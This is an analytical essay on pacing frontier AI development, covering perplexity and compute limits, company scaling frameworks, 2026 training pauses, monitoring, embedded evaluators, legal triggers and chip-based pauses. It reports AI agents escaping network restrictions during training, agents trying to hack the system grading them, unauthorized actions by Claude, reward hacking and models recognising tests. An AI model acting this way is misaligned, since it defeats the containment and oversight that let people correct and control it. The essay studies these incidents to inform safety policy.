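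Like a risk ceiling, this rule would not set the length of the delay, because companies would wait until monitoring improved. If that took longer than their lead over a rival, they would be under pressure to abandon the limit. The rule would also not set the level of risk, because nobody knows how dangerous a model at 0.70 would be.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared log-perplexity with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

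| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Limits on pretraining might also encourage a more dangerous kind of progress by leading companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores or pursue goals that its makers did not intend. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's larger recent models have scored better on automated tests for misalignment than its smaller ones, though they may also be better at recognising tests.

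The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Such a limit would have more effect now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

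Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because log-perplexity is averaged over tokens and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a text into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.99. If another company's model divides the same text into 800 tokens and predicts the whole text equally well, its log-perplexity is 1.24, so it looks weaker. Measuring per character would fix this problem, and an outside body could test every company's models on the same text.

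Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

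Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, also warn of an overhang of better training methods, which companies would keep discovering under the limit and rivals could steal. They suspect existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow at least part of AI development and companies could add further limits later. This is a reasonable defence of a first agreement, as long as companies don't treat that agreement as a substitute for the other limits.

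Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, tests of how well they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also argues for tracking AI's share of the work of building new models and whether monitoring is improving. Companies would find it harder to cheat on all of these measures than on one, but they would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

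### Compute thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use compute to decide which models need more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. None of these thresholds caps how much compute a company may use.

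Computing power is a practical thing to limit because developers can estimate it before training starts, and chips and data centres are hard to hide. But it is becoming a poor guide to capability. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, yet most of these models would apparently fall below California's threshold. It would still have duties under the law if any of its models exceeded that threshold.

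Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, after two years 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that once needed nine times as many. To keep the threshold covering the same capabilities, a government would have to lower it each year, which would bring more and more small developers under the rule.

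Limits on the share of its compute a company may use also become outdated, because the company's total compute grows. If it doubles every six months, 5 percent of the total in two years will equal 80 percent of what the company has today. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as auditors measured how capable the models had become, so even a rule about compute would depend on tests of capability. Compute thresholds are better for choosing which companies to audit than for setting how fast those companies may go.

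## What rules tying training to evidence have AI companies adopted, and how have they worked?

AI companies have mostly tied their limits to what their models can do. Under these *if-then commitments*, if a model shows a specified capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon until filters block that help and the weights are hard to steal. A company can write such a rule without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but it needs a test for the capability and a view about which safeguards would be enough.

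### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put the models of the time at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic would then need better security and stricter controls on use. If its safeguards were inadequate for its models, it would pause training until it had improved them enough.

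The 2023 policy also accounted for growth between tests. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed to set each trigger low enough that a model at the trigger would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test would then have at most two thirds of the dangerous amount at the next. This margin works only if capability rises smoothly with effective compute and the tests detect the rise.

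OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI's 2025 revision has two thresholds. A model with *High* capability makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability opens new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that might resist people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

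All three companies left themselves room to do less if their rivals were less careful. A footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI can make a similar change if it announces it, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on what other developers did.

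The companies described these policies as early drafts. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares if-then commitments to a rough first version of a product, to be tested and improved. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, argues that rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, so critics should judge companies less on rigour than on how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. This is reasonable while nobody knows how to write the details, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company revised a rule because it had learned something or because the rule had become burdensome.

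### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reported that the company previously had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded its safety controls. This requirement applied whatever its rivals were doing, apart from the exception in the 2024 footnote.

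Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. Anthropic also promises to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, but it doesn't have to stop training if it misses a goal.

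Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The danger is real, but in Gan's illustrative model, one company's restraint still achieved about a quarter of what a rule shared by all companies would.

The new promise is also weakest when competition is closest, because if two companies with such a policy were level, neither would have to stop, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead and whether its argument for safety is strong enough. It did at least change the rule before the summer's incidents, so people knew by then that they could no longer rely on the old promise.

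### Deciding when the tests are unclear

In the earlier example, a developer stands to gain 100 or lose 600, so scaling is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 14 percent. If a test left that chance at 20 percent, the developer should stop, even though the system would probably be safe. But a commitment that took effect only after tests had proved that the system had a dangerous capability would let the developer continue.

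Companies have sometimes applied stricter safeguards when they were unsure whether a model needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, so it applied its Level 3 safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. Both companies already had safeguards ready, so they could be cautious without stopping training.

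Anthropic had also relaxed the Level 3 security standard about a week before applying it to Opus 4. The standard no longer required protecting the weights against some insiders who already had access to the systems that process them. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before having to meet it.

Some triggers now depend partly on opinion. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. By November 2025, automated tests could no longer show whether Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed it, so the company relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. These employees knew the model well, but their employer wanted to release it. In all three frameworks, people inside the company decide whether a model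 has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down twice in 2026.

| Slowdown | Occasion | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents during hacking tests | Some hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Better monitoring and isolation |
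| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Stronger safeguards, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| OpenAI, from September 25 | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on the system by testers |
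| Anthropic, November to at least January | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | Company satisfied with security and alignment |

Of the evidence that led companies to slow down, only the signs that OpenAI's new model might be Critical related to a threshold a company had set in advance. The other slowdowns followed incidents or the companies' own judgment. This is a weakness in the frameworks, because they depended on companies foreseeing which evidence would matter, but the companies were most alarmed by how their models behaved during training and testing.

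OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work with Astra, allowed work that met the standard to continue, and kept much of the rest paused. It gave safety research priority in moving to the new systems. This response was more selective than the complete halt the framework's wording suggests, though OpenAI was specifying new safeguards as it went. Altman told Heath, in *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), that OpenAI was holding back its largest run while it studied "various degrees of misalignment".

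OpenAI used the time to close a large gap in its monitoring. It had monitored the training and internal use that it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models above a certain capability. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a better if-then rule than most in the published frameworks because it sets a deadline and requires people to stop if they are still unsure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

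After two weeks of repairs in August, OpenAI reported stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, but these did not prevent another escape about a month later. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that on September 20, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models.

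OpenAI relied on a *safety case*, a structured argument that an activity is safe under stated assumptions. One assumption was that the model couldn't reach the live internet. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI decided never to resume the affected run, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. A safety case can therefore provide triggers for stopping that capability thresholds miss, because the company has a reason to stop when any of its stated assumptions turns out to be false.

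OpenAI set no end date for the pause, which was still in force on October 1. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that four days after the pause began, the company released a new model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. The pause was meant to prevent escapes from OpenAI's research systems, so releasing a finished model didn't break its terms. But the release gave more people access to a dangerous capability while OpenAI was still checking its containment.

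### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic at first seemed less willing to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed the first slowdown in the table. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says Anthropic had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks and had since resumed most of them. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had paused particular kinds of training rather than whole models. However, outsiders learned of the pause only when it was mostly over.

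In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had even tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

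The September essay sets out three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that the company had promised to let others watch it but not to slow down, because every step that would slow it depended on somebody else.

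That was a fair description in September, but Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
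- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Regulators could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of a standard set for its level of capability.

The last principle resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that a public authority would enforce it on every frontier company. Rivals then couldn't gain by ignoring it, and companies would no longer decide whether their own safeguards were good enough to continue.

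Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out in time and then stop. The promise is an if-then commitment with no stated trigger, and it would be much stronger if Amodei named some results that would change his mind.

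### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

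Much of the work during the delay aims to prevent theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it now checks whether the algorithm would make models harder to monitor.

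These changes could prevent some harm, but the number of repairs is weak evidence of how much safer the next model will be. Fixing a security flaw makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights, and perhaps harder for a model to escape, but it doesn't change what the model tries to do. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how often its models misbehaved before and after the alignment work, using tests that the models don't recognise as tests.

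Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by about 30 percent in six weeks. The delay probably slows Anthropic by less than that, because it can keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait that is meant to give people time to study a new frontier model before the company uses it to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Safety and security research is exempt from the wait, but it can begin only once Anthropic has checked that internal use of the model is safe.

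A 14-day wait slows the company very little, and it may be too short for the study it is meant to allow. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. At the same rate of progress, 60 to 90 days would leave AI researchers with models whose time horizons were about 32 to 43 percent shorter than the newest model's, compared with 8 percent for 14 days. Anthropic's own rule would be more useful as an adaptive policy if it said what researchers must establish before the 14 days end, and what happens if they can't.

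### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't easily verify any of these pauses. Amodei's solution is *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Infobae reports that Amodei promised them desks, badges and company computers, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

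In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had received this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Altman had promised to do the same at OpenAI, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

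thezvi welcomes the evaluators but argues that the companies have not given them everything that employee-like access implied, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic showed the problem. Even so, an evaluator could confirm simple facts without revealing secrets, such as when a training run began or whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days.

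Evaluators can report that a company has broken its rule, but they can't stop a training run. Their reports could still discourage companies from breaking rules that are stated precisely. An evaluator can check whether a company waited 14 days, but not whether it was right to feel satisfied with its progress.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

Many critics think these steps serve the companies' interests. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 11 days before the second essay. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October prospectus, and then presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so customers got their new models on time. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the day of the essay, though index funds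 also had to buy them that day.

The prospectus is also evidence that the delay was real. Tech Trenches accepts this because a false statement to investors would expose Anthropic to legal action. Outsiders can't tell whether the run would have started in November anyway, or how much of the delay was for safety.

Others suspect that the companies want rules that keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without mentioning any control over the officials who could switch it off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described the September essay as an attempt to protect American dominance.

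Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. His main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026, probably losing much of its several-month lead. He argues that a company can improve the whole industry by competing on safety, because recruits and customers then expect the same from its rivals. His proposed laws would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden most start-ups, but they would make it more expensive for a start-up to catch up. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

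These answers are more convincing about the release of Mythos, which cost Anthropic sales, than about the six-week delay, whose cost outsiders can't measure. But a precaution can be good for both safety and the share price, so evidence of a commercial motive doesn't show that the precaution fails, as some critics assume. A company's motives matter more for predicting what it will do once caution hurts its business. Both companies have stopped some training for at least a few weeks after an alarming incident, but neither has yet kept a pause in force while a rival overtook it.

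## How can governments stay able to slow AI development in time?

A long pause would probably need governments to enforce it, because a company that paused alone could lose its lead. But governments are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. If a law takes 18 months to take effect and AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reports, horizons will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

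### Setting the trigger early enough

A *trigger* is a stated observation that obliges a government or company to act. If the resulting rule takes L months to arrive, and capability doubles every d months, the trigger can be no higher than

D × 2^(−L/d),

where D is the level at which models become dangerous. The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of D. The 7-month doubling time is the one that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, used in a 2026 report.

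| Time from trigger to rule | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 18 months | 3% | 17% |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 3% |

Suppose models became dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a working year. With an 18-month delay and the faster doubling time, lawmakers would have to start when the time horizon was about 31 hours, close to what METR already measures. If they planned for the slower doubling time but the faster one proved correct, models would reach the dangerous level almost nine months before the rule was in place.

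A trigger this low will often go off when there is no danger. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping causes a loss of 10 but prevents a loss of 600 if the danger is real. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 60 is real. But people get tired of false alarms. If each one made officials 20 percent less likely to act on the next, they would act only about a third of the time after five false alarms.

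Governments can reduce this problem by using the low trigger only to start preparations. If inspectors and legal powers were already in place and a stop took one month, the trigger for stopping could rise from 3 to 82 percent of the dangerous level. Officials could then wait 17 months longer to decide whether to stop, and would have evidence from models with time horizons 26 times as long.

Governments should still begin any pause early enough to leave some margin for cheating. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, points out that if models are closer to being dangerous when a pause begins, anyone who breaks it has less work left to do and can get more help from those models.

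### Buying the option before using it

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well. Companies would report safety tests and security measures to the government, and employees who warned officials of serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would also hire more experts, test models themselves and help companies protect model weights from theft. The paper expects this to take years, so it recommends starting before anyone can be sure that regulation is necessary.

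They think these measures would hardly slow companies down. For example, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

In July 2026, staff at frontier companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a similar request. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they said that the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

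The signatures are evidence of support for having the option to pace automated research, but not for using it, because the signatories disagreed about what should come next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

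The Institute for Progress turned the request into 23 proposed measures. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, at least $84 million a year, and having government and industry build a data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips were doing. Other measures would strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, tighten controls on chip exports, and prepare for verification with China. The institute chose measures that would do little harm, or bring other benefits, if automated AI research turned out not to be dangerous.

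*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* defines pacing as an if-then rule. If automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff into safety research or serving customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues say pacing will be impossible without preparation now, though they aren't certain it would do more good than harm. Some of the preparatory measures may also conflict, since tighter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate on verification.

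Even a well-prepared government can lose the ability to slow AI development as the technology changes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes a model that could build a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett wants governments to track chips and keep chip production concentrated now, because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

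### Could preparation backfire?

Politicians may treat preparation as a substitute for action. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a slowdown will be needed to prevent a loss of 600. Without preparation, officials who decide to act have a 20 percent chance of being in time. Preparation costs 2 and raises that chance to 60 percent. If officials would act on a real danger 90 percent of the time either way, preparation is worth about 20 after its cost. But if having a plan made them so complacent that they acted less than 36 percent of the time, it would be worse than not preparing. To guard against this, a plan should include a trigger and name the person who has to act on it.

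Critics also worry that officials will look for reasons to use new powers. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and want elected politicians to supervise the regulators. In the same example, if an unnecessary slowdown lost 40, preparation would still be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of such a slowdown by about 54 percentage points when there was no danger. This large margin would shrink if the restrictions were hard to remove.

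Others think light measures will come too late. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. That agreement would need many of the same inspectors and chip records, so preparing them now would still be useful. The disagreement is about whether training should continue in the meantime. If Barnett is right that one dangerous model could end the option to slow down, continuing is much riskier than Winter and Bullock suggest.

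### What the law allows

US law offers few ways to slow frontier training. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would add a power to block models. The table compares the bill with existing laws.

| Law or bill | What the government can do | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Make large developers publish safety policies | Nothing, but it can't stop training |
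| EU AI Act | Require developers to reduce risks; restrict or recall a model in the European market | That the step is necessary and appropriate |
| US export-control law, as used in June 2026 | Restrict foreign nationals' access to a named model | A national security concern, which it need not make public |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Block a model | An imminent catastrophic risk, in court |

Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring danger to be "imminent" is a problem when decisions are slow. If "imminent" meant that a catastrophe was likely within a month, and the court took two months to rule, the ruling would come too late. Evidence of imminent danger may also never appear if a model behaves well until it can take control. The trigger in Amodei's November proposal, inadequate safeguards, is better because regulators would not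 have to prove that disaster was near.

Legislators could also write a trigger into a statute, so that a restriction would take effect without another vote. That would save a lot of time in the United States, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But a trigger in a statute can quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though they note that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can give agencies.

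Governments can act faster with emergency powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can require a licence for particular exports by sending a company a private letter. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never so broadly. It ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

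That speed had drawbacks. The government issued the order without explaining it publicly, and some observers suspected that it was singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model itself. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them to punish its opponents. A narrow statute that specified when officials could stop a training run, with court review afterwards, would be nearly as fast and harder to abuse.

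An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken restriction, but the restriction may also lapse while the danger remains. If Congress had to pass a new law every six months to keep a pause in force, a few opponents could end it by delaying the vote. One solution is to let an agency renew the pause for short periods if it publishes its evidence, and require Congress to vote only after a year or two. Reviews also have to keep up with the technology. The EU AI Act schedules a full evaluation every four years. At the present rate, time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold between evaluations. The European Commission can change the Act's compute threshold sooner.

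### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has already put a long pause on research that might cause a catastrophe. *Gain-of-function* experiments give a virus new abilities, often to find out which natural strains could start a pandemic. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year, then resumed it.

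Accidents at government laboratories prompted the official pause, though none involved gain-of-function experiments. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a government storeroom. On October 17 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It asked scientists already funded to pause such work voluntarily.

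The pause came only three or four months after the accidents because the government was paying for the research and didn't need a new law. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the pause halted 21 projects at first, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue.

Officials used the three years to commission a study of the risks and benefits and to consult an advisory board, but this did not settle how dangerous the experiments were. The study, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, found that only some of the experiments could add much to the risk of a pandemic. It compared the dangers of different experiments but could not give reliable absolute probabilities, because there was too little data on accidents and human error. Outside experts disagreed enormously. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas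 Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this work had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier put it at less than once in 33 billion years.

The NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months. Under the new policy, a government panel would review the most dangerous proposals before they received funding. In 2019 the magazine *Science* revealed that the panel had approved projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without a public announcement. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote stricter rules.

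One grant from this period shows how even a precise trigger can fail when the funder relies on researchers to report that they have reached it. In 2016 the NIH let the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance continue work on bat coronaviruses, but required it to stop and report at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original strain. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result immediately, which EcoHealth disputed.

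The pause is encouraging evidence that a government can stop research quickly and later replace the stop with a narrower rule. But it gives little reason to expect that a pause will reveal how large the risk is. It also relied on the government's control over research funding, which governments don't have for frontier AI because companies pay for their own training.

### A pause built into the chips

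Frontier companies can do without government money but still need chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a *hardwired pause* that could last about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. Krueger (2026), who co-authored the proposal, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that these chips would be no use for advancing AI even if someone stole or smuggled them. Governments would monitor the existing chips and gradually retire them, while people kept using the AI they already had.

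Very few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need. Governments could therefore monitor or halt production, and nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

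Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. Krueger says governments could locate more than 99.9 percent of them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, another co-author, William Fithian, estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If the world had 30 million chips, an invented figure, the missing 0.1 percent would be 30,000. If someone could gather all 30,000 in secret, they would need about 17 months to complete a run that took 100,000 chips five months.

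Anthropic was less optimistic in June, warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). That is true of small runs, and better algorithms could make small runs dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after ten years two chips could do what once took 100,000. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large experiments, but even at a factor of 1.5 a year, about 1,700 chips would be enough after ten years. A ten-year pause would therefore almost certainly need limits on research as well as chips. Research is harder to inspect, and Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly.

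Fithian and two other co-authors, Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday, acknowledge in Mint that the length of the pause would depend on such gains in efficiency. They also warn that the pause might fail without a good enough census of chips, and that today's leading AI companies could become protected monopolies. They suggest that scientists could still train models for approved research at shared, internationally supervised sites.

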